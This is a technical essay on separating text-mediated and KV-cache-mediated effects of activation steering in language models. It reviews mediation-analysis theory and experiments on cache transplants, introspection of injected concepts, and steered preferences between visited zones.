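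For their text channel, Berg and Kaiser replay the whole transcript of 12 visits, so if altered entries from the first visit changed the wording of the fifth, the result counts as text. This includes passages about the zone they never steered, if the model wrote them after a steered visit. The method is sensible for studying what the final decision depends on, given the finished transcript, but it doesn't show how the transcript came to contain those words.

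### Three procedures that measure different things

Researchers can treat the whole text as one mediator and get the natural indirect effect by replaying the steered text with the intervention off. This method counts every change in the finished text as token-mediated, however it came about.

Researchers can also rebuild the cache after every sampled token by running the unmodified model on the text so far. The intervention still affects which token is sampled at the step where it acts, but only tokens can carry its influence from one step to the next.

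Or they can keep the altered cache and force the baseline text, which the model wrote without the intervention. This gives the natural direct effect.

| Procedure | Effect on the second token | Effect on the later answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole steered text, clean cache | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Clean cache after every token | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Baseline text, altered cache | 0.20 | 0 |

(In the bottom row, the experimenter forces only the first token when measuring the second, and reads off the second token's probability.)

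The last two procedures together account for the whole effect on the second token but only 0.16 of the 0.36 effect on the answer. The missing 0.20 arises because the altered cache changes the second token, which then changes the answer. Using a clean cache after every token blocks the first of these steps, and forcing the baseline text blocks the second. A researcher who ran only these two procedures might attribute the missing 0.20 to an interaction between text and cache, although the example contains no such interaction.

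Stepwise clean-cache generation would only about double the number of passes, from 300 to 600 for a 300-token response, because the earlier cache entries are already clean and only the newest position needs a new entry. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes a similar loop, built for a different purpose, that runs the model twice on each token with the same stored cache. The first pass only measures activations, and the program discards its output. The second pass applies the steering, picks the next token and updates the cache. To keep the cache clean, the experimenter would instead use the steered pass only to pick the token and an unsteered pass to write the cache entries.

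Researchers can also vary how many tokens count as the mediator. With a mediator window of k tokens, the altered model generates the first k tokens, the experimenter rebuilds the cache without the intervention, and the unmodified model continues. In the two-token example, the effect is 0.16 with a window of one token and 0.36 with a window of two.

Testing windows of different lengths would show whether Belitsky and colleagues' cache edit lengthens answers mainly through the first few words. If the longer answers required a 50-token window, the altered cache would have to keep influencing word choices well into the response.

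### One variable with two values

The missing 0.20 is a path-specific effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines such effects on a causal diagram, where the researcher chooses which arrows may transmit the treatment's influence. Along every other arrow, a variable passes on the value it would have had without the treatment.

Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors give antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia must then take its value under AZT for its direct effect on survival, but its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call a variable that must take two conflicting values in this way a recanting witness. The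 same question about painkillers doesn't create this conflict, because headaches in this diagram affect survival only through painkillers.

They prove that even unlimited experiments can't determine an effect with a recanting witness. The proof uses two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of people, and a witness that is 0 or 1:

| Type | Witness in population 1, untreated → treated | Witness in population 2, untreated → treated |
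| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Second | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Third | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, the witness is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so every experiment gives the same results in both. Suppose one path uses the untreated value and the other uses the treated value, and the outcome is certain if either value is 1 and has probability 1/2 otherwise. In population 1, everyone has a 1 in at least one condition, so the outcome always occurs. In population 2, the third type has a 0 in both conditions, so the outcome occurs with probability 5/6. Telling the populations apart would require observing the same person both with and without treatment.

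### The first token as a recanting witness

The same problem comes up as soon as we divide a response into an early and a later part. The early part affects the final answer both directly and through what the model writes next. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) separates the paths in such a system by switching them from treated to untreated one at a time. One of the resulting mean outcomes requires the early variable to take two values at once.

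In the two-token example, suppose the model now answers A exactly when its two tokens match. The cache affects the second token but has no direct effect on the answer. The table shows what happens when we switch one path at a time. Its last two columns differ in whether the steered and unsteered first tokens are sampled with the same random number or with separate ones.

| First token used for the answer | First token used to draw the second | Cache | Rate of A, shared number | Rate of A, separate numbers |
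| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steered | steered | altered | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| unsteered | steered | altered | 0.52 | 0.456 |
| unsteered | unsteered | altered | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| unsteered | unsteered | clean | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the second row, the first token has to take two values. With a shared number, the steered and unsteered versions are both 1 in 40% of runs and both 0 in 20%. In the remaining 40%, only the steered version is 1. The second token matches the unsteered version with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 in these three cases, which gives a mean of 0.52. With separate numbers, the two versions agree less often and the mean is 0.456.

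The first token's direct effect on the answer is therefore 0.24 or 0.304, and its effect through the second token is −0.16 or −0.224. The total effect is 0.04 either way. The effect from the cache through the second token is also the same either way, at −0.04, because the first token has its unsteered value in both rows used to calculate it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) likewise defines the effect through a second mediator with the first mediator held at its untreated value.

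A researcher cannot obtain the second row for a patient, but can for a language model. The researcher saves the random numbers, generates both versions of the first token, lets the model write the second token after one of them, and then substitutes the other before asking the question. Avin and colleagues' theorem still holds, but rerunning the sampler provides both values of the witness in a single case, which their experiments could not.

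The researcher's result still depends on the sampler, as it does when the question is what one particular response would have been. This seems a good reason to avoid effects that need a recanting token, or at least to report them under more than one way of linking the draws. The linking wouldn't matter if the two tokens influenced the answer additively, and Avin and colleagues also mention linear models as an exception to their result.

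The cache can also be a recanting witness, since it affects both later tokens and the answer, but this causes no problem. For a given text, the cache depends only on whether the intervention was on, so an experimenter can store both versions and use each where the definition requires it, without linking any random draws.

### Splitting the intervention into switches

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that an effect avoids the problem if each arrow leaving the treatment has a single setting, on or off, that applies to everything downstream of it. This suggests asking what happens when one part of the treatment is on and another is off, instead of asking what value a mediator would have had.

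*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) traces this idea to Robins and Richardson in 2011. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser later developed it in *An interventionist approach to mediation analysis*, and others call the results separable effects. In *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023), the treatment has one component that works through the mediator and one that works outside it. In an ordinary trial, patients get both components or neither. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) notes that a future trial could set the components independently and test whether each affects only its own part of the process.

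Researchers can already run that trial on a language model. Here one switch lets the intervention influence the draw of the first token, another puts the altered entries into the cache, and the model then continues freely:

| Token switch | Cache switch | Probability that the second token is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | 0.36 |
| on | off | 0.52 |
| off | on | 0.56 |
| on | on | 0.72 |

None of these four numbers depends on how the sampler links steered and unsteered runs. The second row is the stepwise clean-cache procedure. The third row differs from forcing the baseline text because the altered cache can change the second token. If the later answer copies that token, the answer's probability also rises by 0.20, an increase that was missing when the baseline text was forced.

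*Insights* warns that separable effects no longer isolate the path through the mediator if the treatment changes another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In its example of knee surgery, where walking speed is the mediator, the quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are clearly separate components, but both probably affect how fast the patient walks. Similarly, the effect of the cache switch can't be read as the part that bypasses the text, because the altered cache also changes later tokens. The 0.20 is better described as the effect of storing altered entries, by whatever path it reaches the answer.

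### When steering stays on

Many experiments steer at every step, so each step is a new intervention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, point out that continued steering directly modifies the representations at generated positions, in addition to any lasting effects of earlier steering. This makes it easy to double-count the steering vector's direct effect on the token being sampled.

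In the original two-token example, suppose steering is also on at the second step and directly adds 0.10 to the chance that the second token is 1. The total effect is now 0.46. With a clean cache after every token, the effect is 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26. With the baseline first token, an altered cache and steering on at the second draw, it is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. These sum to 0.56, more than the total, because both include the direct 0.10. If steering is off at the second draw in the second procedure, its effect is 0.20 and the double counting is gone.

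Two switches per step would give a 300-token response 600 switches, too many to test in every combination. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) considers splitting the treatment in two at every time point, but shows that one can instead define a whole strategy at the start. For generation, this could mean comparing a few fixed rules, such as "steer every draw but never store altered entries" or "store altered entries but never steer a draw".

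The first of these rules would test Belitsky and colleagues' claim that ordinary steering amplifies from step to step. If the amplification happens in the cache, cleaning the cache after every token should produce fewer broken responses at the same steering strength, but it should make little difference if the amplification happens because odd text leads to odder text.

### How a small cache effect can become text

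Suppose the altered cache raises the chance that a sentence starts with "However" from 0.50 to 0.55 and has no other effect. The model later picks option A 90% of the time after "However" and 10% of the time otherwise, so the rate of A rises by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04. When the whole text is replayed, the entire rise counts as token-mediated, and forcing the baseline text shows no hidden-state effect on the later choice. Using a clean cache after every token removes the effect.

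Over a long response, there could be many such cases, and a slight but persistent influence of the cache could end up almost entirely in the text channel. This is a theoretical argument, since no steering experiment seems to have measured how much of a text effect starts this way.

Research on rounding errors makes the argument more plausible, although rounding is a different intervention from steering. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts under greedy decoding in two 16-bit formats. The outputs differed for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. On maths problems with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 outputs diverged. Where they diverged, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in matched cases that agreed. Whether a token flipped depended mainly on how close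 the top two tokens already were, and the rounding error built up in the layers did not distinguish steps where a token flipped from steps where none did.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines token flips caused by changes in batch size. Fine-tuning a model to keep a wider gap between its top tokens reduced the share of divergent outputs from 53.8% to 38.1%, while the largest rounding disturbance stayed the same. If altered cache entries work similarly, how much of their influence reaches the text will depend heavily on how many near-ties between top tokens the response contains.

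Different text doesn't always change the outcome. Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produced identical code in the two formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, yet the programs passed or failed alike in 97.6%. But on maths problems, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong. There is no reason to expect rounding to favour one answer over another, so many of the flips it causes should cancel out on average. A steering vector could push many near-ties the same way, so their effects would add up.

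To measure how much the altered cache affects the final answer through later words, an experimenter could steer the model for a short span, switch the steering off and let the model continue twice, once with the altered cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the words generated under steering. Before asking the final question, the experimenter would replay each full text with a clean cache so that altered entries could not directly influence the answer. Any remaining average difference between the answers would come from words that the altered cache had changed.

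## What can cached states carry when the text is identical?

Several experiments keep every token the same and change only the cached states. Each measures controlled direct effects for texts that the experimenters supplied or checked. Most of these texts are short, which makes it easier to see what the changed states contain.

### The second digit of a sum

Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer Google model, writes a two-digit answer as two tokens, which is about the shortest text in which a cached state can matter. Juan and colleagues gave it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99. They worked with the residual stream after layer 43 at the last token of the prompt.

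They first looked for a small set of directions that controls the answer. They trained 22 directions so that copying the coordinates along them from one run to another would make the second run give the first run's answer. This worked in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and whether the problem was given as text or an image.

They then split the 22 directions into two groups. Nine contain all the overlap with the unembedding directions that distinguish the ten digits, so they directly affect which digit comes next. The other 13 are orthogonal to those unembedding directions. Copying only the nine from another run made the model write that run's first digit with probability 94.7%, compared with 14.0% when copying only the other 13.

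To see what the 13 directions do, the researchers took their two groups from different answers. Suppose the original answer is 31. They set the nine readout directions as if the answer were 52 and the other 13 as if it were 57. Both call for a 5 first. They then fed the 5 to the model, left the altered cache in place, made no further change and read the probabilities for the next digit. The table shows averages over 1,536 sampled cases, with 52 and 57 standing in for all the pairs they used:

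| Readout directions from | Other 13 directions from | Probability of 2 next | Probability of 7 next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| 52 | original run | 0.132 | 0.087 |

In the second row, 7 was the most probable next digit in 77.6% of cases. When the 13 directions came from an unrelated number that also began with 5, the probability of 7 was only 0.020, so the effect depends on which number they encode.

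The supplied text was also natural in both conditions. When the model wrote the first digit itself, it gave the 5 a probability of 0.963 in the first condition and 0.965 in the second. The comparison therefore does not force on the model a text it would almost never have written.

Juan and colleagues also tracked the change through the layers at the second digit's position. They compared the difference between the two edited runs with the natural difference between runs that answer 57 and 52, using only the directions that distinguish digits. The cosine similarity was 0.11 at layer 44, 0.72 at layer 45 and 0.85 in the final layer. So the stored information starts to favour a particular digit only after the new position has attended to the altered entries. By the layer rule, an edit after layer 43 can alter entries only in the last few layers, and altering those was enough to determine the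 digit.

Of the 22 directions, 13 barely affect the current digit and largely determine the next one. This is more informative than finding the second digit in the full set, which is expected because the researchers trained the directions to control the whole answer. Both arms contain an edit, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing one edit with another. Juan and colleagues report the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

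### A small push near a tie

*When Every Choice Is Correct* reports a much smaller effect. Qwen3-4B had to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and raising the activation of one MLP neuron at the position before the answer changed the answer from 17 to 15. After the shared first digit, 1, the log-odds of 7 against 5 fell from 0.39 to −0.03 nats. The average probabilities in the table above correspond to a shift of about 7 nats.

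This small shift changed the answer only because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The experimenters chose the prompt after seeing the answer change. Across 18 prompts, the median gap between 17 and 15 was 19.8 nats, compared with 0.39 for this one. On a new prompt, a 5% stronger edit lowered the log-odds of 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57. That shift was almost as large, but the model still answered 17.

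On the original prompt, layers 32 and 33 carried most of the effect. Swapping only the values in those layers between the edited and unedited runs produced about 54% of the full shift, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. This suggests the edit affected what later positions read more than where they attended, although changing either the keys or the values can also change the queries in later layers.

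The experimenters then recorded what the 32 attention heads in layer 33 output when reading the unedited values, and copied those outputs into the edited run. Copying one head's output moved the log-odds by 0.153 nats, while copying the other 31 together moved them by 0.034. Yet both changes had almost the same immediate effect on the scores of 7 and 5, at 0.022 and 0.023 nats. The difference arose in the MLPs of the last two layers. When the experimenters held the outputs of these MLPs fixed, the gap between the two effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats. A direct readout of what attention retrieved from the cache would therefore have missed most of the single head's influence.

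### A fact stored over a row of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler with no information for a reader, either rows of dots or counting sequences, between a question and the place for the answer. The filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations.

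To test whether the model uses what it stores at the dots, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They ran one question, the donor, and copied its cached entries at the dots into the run for the other question, the target. They left the target's visible text and the cached entries for its question unchanged. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking. The model gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where the donor run had been right and the target run wrong.

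The result also holds for values the model has to calculate. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant raised the donor's answer from about 236th place to 15th. The target's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it changed to the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the changed answers were therefore wrong for both questions, which suggests the transplant also disrupts the calculation.

The rise in the donor's answer probably depends on which cache entries are transplanted, not just on how many. In a test with questions that add two facts, transplanting the entries at all the filler positions in a run with 50 dots moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was easiest to read moved it up 65 places. Transplanting the 41 other positions moved it up only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer.

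Outright changes may be rare because the target's own question is still in the cache. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that figure fell to 3 or 4%, and with 100 dots, 18% of the attention went to the filler. The answer can therefore draw on both the question and the filler's cached states, which disagree.

These experiments show that cached entries at uninformative tokens can hold a fact that later positions use. But nobody intervened in the donor run, so the experiments don't show that the entries hold anything beyond what the donor's whole text determines.

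A model can also write the dots itself. When instructed to write filler instead of reasoning in words, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots.

### Asking about an injected concept

*Latent Introspection* is closer to an ordinary steering experiment, because the experimenters added a vector that did not come from the text. They steered a Qwen model while it cached the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected something. They used vectors for nine concepts, including cats, death and programming.

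With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the experimenters added a document to the first message, explaining how a model could read its earlier states through the cache and quoting the abstract of a paper on introspection, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The vector was active while the model read this document, so the added text also increased the number of altered cache entries. But filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question, so length doesn't explain the result.

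The document had very different effects in other models. The table gives the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so 50% is chance:

| Model | No document | With the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama's score fell mainly because, with the document, it output "yes" in 97% of the cases without an injection, which a detection rate alone would not show.

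In another test, the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list. The experimenters read its choice at layer 62 of 64 with a logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Under the most favourable prompt, the lens identified programming in 99.9% of cases, death in 89% and truth in 86%, but never cats or bread. The signal weakens in the final layers, so these rates do not measure how often the model would name the concept.

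Mutual information is a fairer summary, since always guessing the same concept scores zero. It measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about which concept was injected. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, and the prompt with the explanatory document gave 1.05. With that document, the reading favoured programming in 43% of all trials, though it was injected in only one in nine. The 99.7% success rate for programming therefore overstates how well the reading identified that concept.

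The control results were mixed. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and answers to simple factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts these shifts were larger than those for the question about injection. With a poetic document, an injection made "yes" less likely.

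These shifts are a problem for the claim that the model notices the injection, because a concept vector might leave a trace that affects many uncertain answers without the model recognising it as foreign. The paper acknowledges that its evidence doesn't rule this out for the concept readings. The interpretation hardly matters for showing a hidden-state effect, because with the words fixed, even a changed answer about snakes must come from the cache. Berg and Kaiser's valence experiments use the same logic but ask the model to make a choice, so they don't depend on whether it can report on its own states.

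### Words the model did not choose

The abstract in that document comes from a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who injected concepts into Claude models. *Latent Introspection* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey also studied whether a model accepts a prefilled word, which an experimenter puts into its reply, as one it intended. His abstract reports that some models can tell their own outputs from prefilled ones by recalling their earlier intentions.

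In an untouched model, a word such as "bread" leaves the same cached entries whether the model sampled it or an experimenter typed it. The cache therefore can't record who chose the word, although the result above is easy to misread as evidence that it does. The model can only judge whether it was likely to write "bread", which the preceding text already determines. It would have the same reason to disown a very unlikely word that it had sampled by chance.

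An experimenter can still use a prefilled word to test the hidden-state route by also changing the states before it. For example, the experimenter could add a vector for "bread" while the model caches the earlier text, keep every token the same, remove the vector, and ask the model whether it intended the word. If the model accepts the word as intended more often, the altered cache entries must be responsible. The model would be wrong about its own reply, since the experimenter supplied the word.

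### Why training creates states that matter later

Language models are trained to predict each next token, but their hidden states can also hold information that helps predict later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because they will help at later positions, even if they don't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful later too.

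Pre-caching is possible because the prediction error at position 50 also depends on what the model stored at position 10, so ordinary training adjusts the weights partly to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed this effect with what they call myopic training, in which the computation at each position is trained only to reduce the error in predicting the next token. If myopic training makes the model much worse, pre-caching was important.

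They first built a task in which storing something early should help. The inputs are random numbers. The correct output is usually the current number, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. A small model can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but not if it has to compute all ten at once. With p = 0.3, the scaled error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero gives 1.26. With p = 0.01, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being used, but the errors were still 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training.

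On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier states, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Wu and colleagues started with Pythia models that had already had ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect how well the models adapted to myopic training.

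In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third source, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model may also compute it at others where it has no immediate use.

They also found that myopic training had a much larger effect in tiny models that learned to write children's stories, where it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This 0.76 gap is six times the gap in GPT-2, so size can't be the only factor, although the two studies used different texts and training set-ups. Features such as parts of speech developed about as well under myopic training as under ordinary training, but the feature for a token's position in the story began to depend on pre-caching partway through ordinary training.

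Rofin and colleagues also measured the hidden-state route in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at one position, kept the text the same, and compared the change in the next-token prediction with the change in all later predictions. Features with an extremely high or low ratio of later to immediate effects were more often about code and other formal text. Features that helped predict words up to five tokens ahead tended to have lower ratios. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs. This evidence is less direct than a training experiment because it uses only the finished model.

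The sums and the dots may have different explanations. To write the 5 in 17 + 35 = 52, a model has to account for the one carried from 7 + 5. Information about the second digit therefore helps the model predict the first, so breadcrumbs could explain part of what Juan and colleagues found. However, the model can work out the carry without computing the exact second digit.

At a dot followed by another dot, however, Mozart's age at death doesn't help predict the next token. In a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found signs that pre-caching causes calculation over filler. Circuit sharing could also explain this calculation, since the weights that look up the fact at the answer position also run at every dot. On the equation problems, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appear across layers in the same order at the dots as they do at the answer position without filler,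 which fits circuit sharing.

A steering vector alters keys and values directly, so it doesn't depend on a feature the model learned to store for later use. A vector that resembles a feature the model normally reads from earlier positions is still likely to have more effect than a random one, as with the injected concepts.

### When copied states bring their text with them

Copying hidden states between runs doesn't always isolate hidden-state-mediated effects. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B maths problems from GSM8K under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final answer. They copied the hidden state of one token in the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

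Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one copied state led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. But the 99.5% and 99.7% figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, and there are many attempts. A problem with 150 tokens of reasoning gives 2,400 attempts across 16 of Llama's layers. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Single attempts in Llama actually succeeded about 20 to 31% of the time, depending on the group of layers, and this rate is a better measure of what a typical state contains.

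The content of the states clearly matters, because when Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% of the attempts still worked. But the states came from a run whose text included the reasoning, and the receiving run's text did not. If the reasoning contains "16 − 3 = 13", the state at the next word can include the 13 because the model has just written it. The copied state then carries information that has already passed through tokens, so the result can't show how much of that information would have reached the answer without the tokens.

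Text that the model generates after the copy can also affect its answer. States from verbs and names often led the model to write out correct reasoning, while states from numbers and operators more often produced short answers that were rarely right. So a copied state may often work by getting the model to write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to, and that text then leads it to the answer. This could also explain why random vectors sometimes worked, since a strong disturbance may be enough to make the model stop following the instruction.

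The filler transplants also use states from another text, but the model answers straight after the dots, so it cannot write out new reasoning first. To isolate the effect of hidden states in written reasoning, an experimenter would have to give both runs the same problem and the same reasoning, alter the cached states of the reasoning in only one run, and measure the probability of the right answer before the model writes anything else.

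## How much of a steered preference comes from the text and how much from the cache?

Because the experiments with digits, dots and injected concepts keep the text fixed, they can show that the hidden-state route exists, but not how it compares with the token route. Berg and Kaiser measure both routes for the same behaviour, a model's choice between two places it has "visited".

The reason for studying a model's choices is that its answers to direct questions about its own state are hard to interpret. Those answers might come from introspection, but they might also come from patterns in human writing or a script learned in training. The reasoning is that if a model has a stake in whether its state is good or bad, it should prefer the place where its state was good.

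### Two zones and twelve visits

For each session, a program randomly draws two meaningless zone names from a list of 12. The model visits each zone six times, in mixed order, and writes a reply of at most 70 tokens about being there on each visit. Steering is on during visits to one zone, including while the model reads the prompt, and off during visits to the other zone and the final choice.

The steering vector is meant to represent valence, or how good or bad a state is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). The vector comes from the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Berg and Kaiser added it at the steered model's middle layer. A dose of 1 is full strength in the pleasant direction, and −1 is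 the same strength in the unpleasant direction.

Excerpts from OLMo-2-32B show how strongly steering affects the writing. With positive steering, the model describes a walk through a forest with birdsong and a brook. With negative steering, it describes crushing silence and flickering lights that cast menacing shadows. In the full transcript of one negative session, the other zone is a bustling city with music and laughter, even though steering was off during those visits. This may be a coincidence, but if steering one zone tends to brighten the description of the other, then part of the text's effect comes from passages the model wrote with steering off.

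### Matching the measurements to the formal effects

Berg and Kaiser don't use the terms of mediation analysis, so the mapping below of those terms onto their designs is an interpretation. The outcome is the choice margin, which is positive when the model favours the steered zone.

| Measurement | Formal effect |
| --- | --- |
| Margin after steered generation, with the original cache | total effect |
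| Margin after replaying the steered text without steering | natural indirect effect |
| Original margin minus replayed margin | total direct effect |
| Change in margin when steering is on only during replay of unsteered text | natural direct effect |
| Third row minus fourth row | interaction |

The first two rows need no baseline, because the margin should average zero in unsteered sessions.

For many of their tests, Berg and Kaiser report the slope of a line fitted to these margins across negative and positive doses. The slope measures only the part of the effect that changes sign with the vector. If the margin rises by 1.2 nats at a dose of 1 and falls by 0.8 nats at −1, the slope is 1.0. If the disturbance itself lowered the margin by 0.5 nats at both doses, the slope would be zero.

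### Both routes matter in OLMo

Over 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, passages about the steered zone became more pleasant as the dose rose, according to ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the experimenters replayed these transcripts without steering, the choice margin also rose with the dose. So the words alone were enough to shift the choice through the token route.

The margin generally rose more steeply with the original cache. The difference between the two margins also increased with the dose. Eight random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In another 160 sessions, the model wrote all the text without steering, and steering was on only while it rebuilt the cache for one zone. The margin again rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as the cache had added in the first design.

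Berg and Kaiser plot these effects without dividing the total into shares. The session in which steered replay raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53 nats gives a sense of scale, however. The model wrote all of its text without steering, and by chance it made one zone cosy, with the scent of lavender and a crackling fire, and the other zone sterile and bright. It favoured the cosy zone before any steering, and the steered cache added 1.75 nats to that preference. So in this session a full-strength change to the cache was worth about as much as an ordinary difference between two descriptions. (The original 1.78 nats may also include a liking for the cosy zone's name or for its position, since the question named it last.)

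The interaction seems to be small. Berg and Kaiser ran both designs with the same code on 40 matched runs per model. The two estimates of the hidden-state effect differed detectably in three of the seven models, by 11 to 16% of the effect. If each route contributed 1 nat on its own and the interaction added 0.14, the text's share of the total would be 47% if we changed the text first and 53% if we changed the cache first. This difference is small compared with the examples in which the interaction makes up most of the effect. But 40 runs could miss a smaller gap in the other four models. The result also applies only to log-odds, so the interaction could be much larger on the probability scale.

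### Five models out of seven

The abstract presents the main findings as holding across all seven models, but the body of the paper is more careful. It counts a robust hidden-state effect in five. The second column of the table shows this count, and the third shows whether the valence vector had a larger effect than all 24 random directions when the visits contained no descriptions:

| Model | Robust hidden-state effect | Beats random directions without descriptions | Recall of the text at high doses |
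| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-32B | yes | yes | stable |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | yes | stable |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | yes | stable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | yes | stable |
| Mistral-Small-24B | yes | yes | worse |
| Qwen3-32B | no | yes | stable |
| Gemma-3-27B | no | no | worse |

The count of five depends on the source of the text. Besides OLMo, four models showed a similar pattern with fixed unsteered text, but only three did when the text came from steered generation.

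Gemma shifted away from the steered zone whatever the vector, and it also responded strongly to random directions. Its choices may still depend on internal representations of value. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in the same model that tracks which tasks it prefers, and steering along that direction changed its choices. The valence vector may be a poor match for what Gemma uses, or the dose may have been too low. Gemma's full dose was the lowest of the seven relative to the size of its residual stream.

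Mistral had the highest full dose, and its recall of the passages got worse as the dose increased. Memory loss probably doesn't explain all of its hidden-state effect. If positive and negative steering damage recall equally, the damage should push the choice in the same direction under both, so memory loss alone would produce a slope of zero.

### Does steering make the zone attractive or just its name?

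Asking which zone the model would avoid helps separate a preference for the zone from a tendency to say its name. In every model that had shown an effect with the original question, the effect changed sign, and in most it became substantially stronger.

The stronger effect for "avoid" than for "continue" also suggests that naming bias hid part of the preference instead of creating it. Suppose steering changes the margin by 1.0 nats for "continue" and by −1.6 for "avoid". Half the difference, 1.3 nats, is the effect through preference. Half the sum, −0.3 nats, is naming bias, so positive steering makes the name slightly less likely apart from preference. This assumes that preference affects both answers equally strongly. It might not, because a question about what to avoid may depend more on unpleasant associations than a question about where to continue.

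The experimenters also replayed steered text with the sign of the vector reversed, using 60 runs per model and dose. This paired pleasant descriptions with a cache built under unpleasant steering. The reversed vector generally moved the choice in the opposite direction. Berg and Kaiser conclude that steering hidden in the cache can reverse a preference that the text supports. The chart they cite shows changes relative to unsteered replay, which can't establish the claim on their own. For example, if the text adds 3 nats of preference for the steered zone and the reversed cache subtracts 2, the model still prefers that zone.

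In each of the five models with a robust valence effect, vectors for unrelated contrasts such as indoor/outdoor had smaller effects than the valence vector. These vectors were all nearly orthogonal to the valence vector. Some shifted the choice in the same direction whether they were added or subtracted, which looks like a reaction to disturbance. But there were only three of these contrasts, and none is an obvious alternative explanation for the valence effect. Familiarity, agreement or confidence would be more plausible alternatives, because a model might choose a zone it associates with "yes" for reasons that have little to do with feeling good there.

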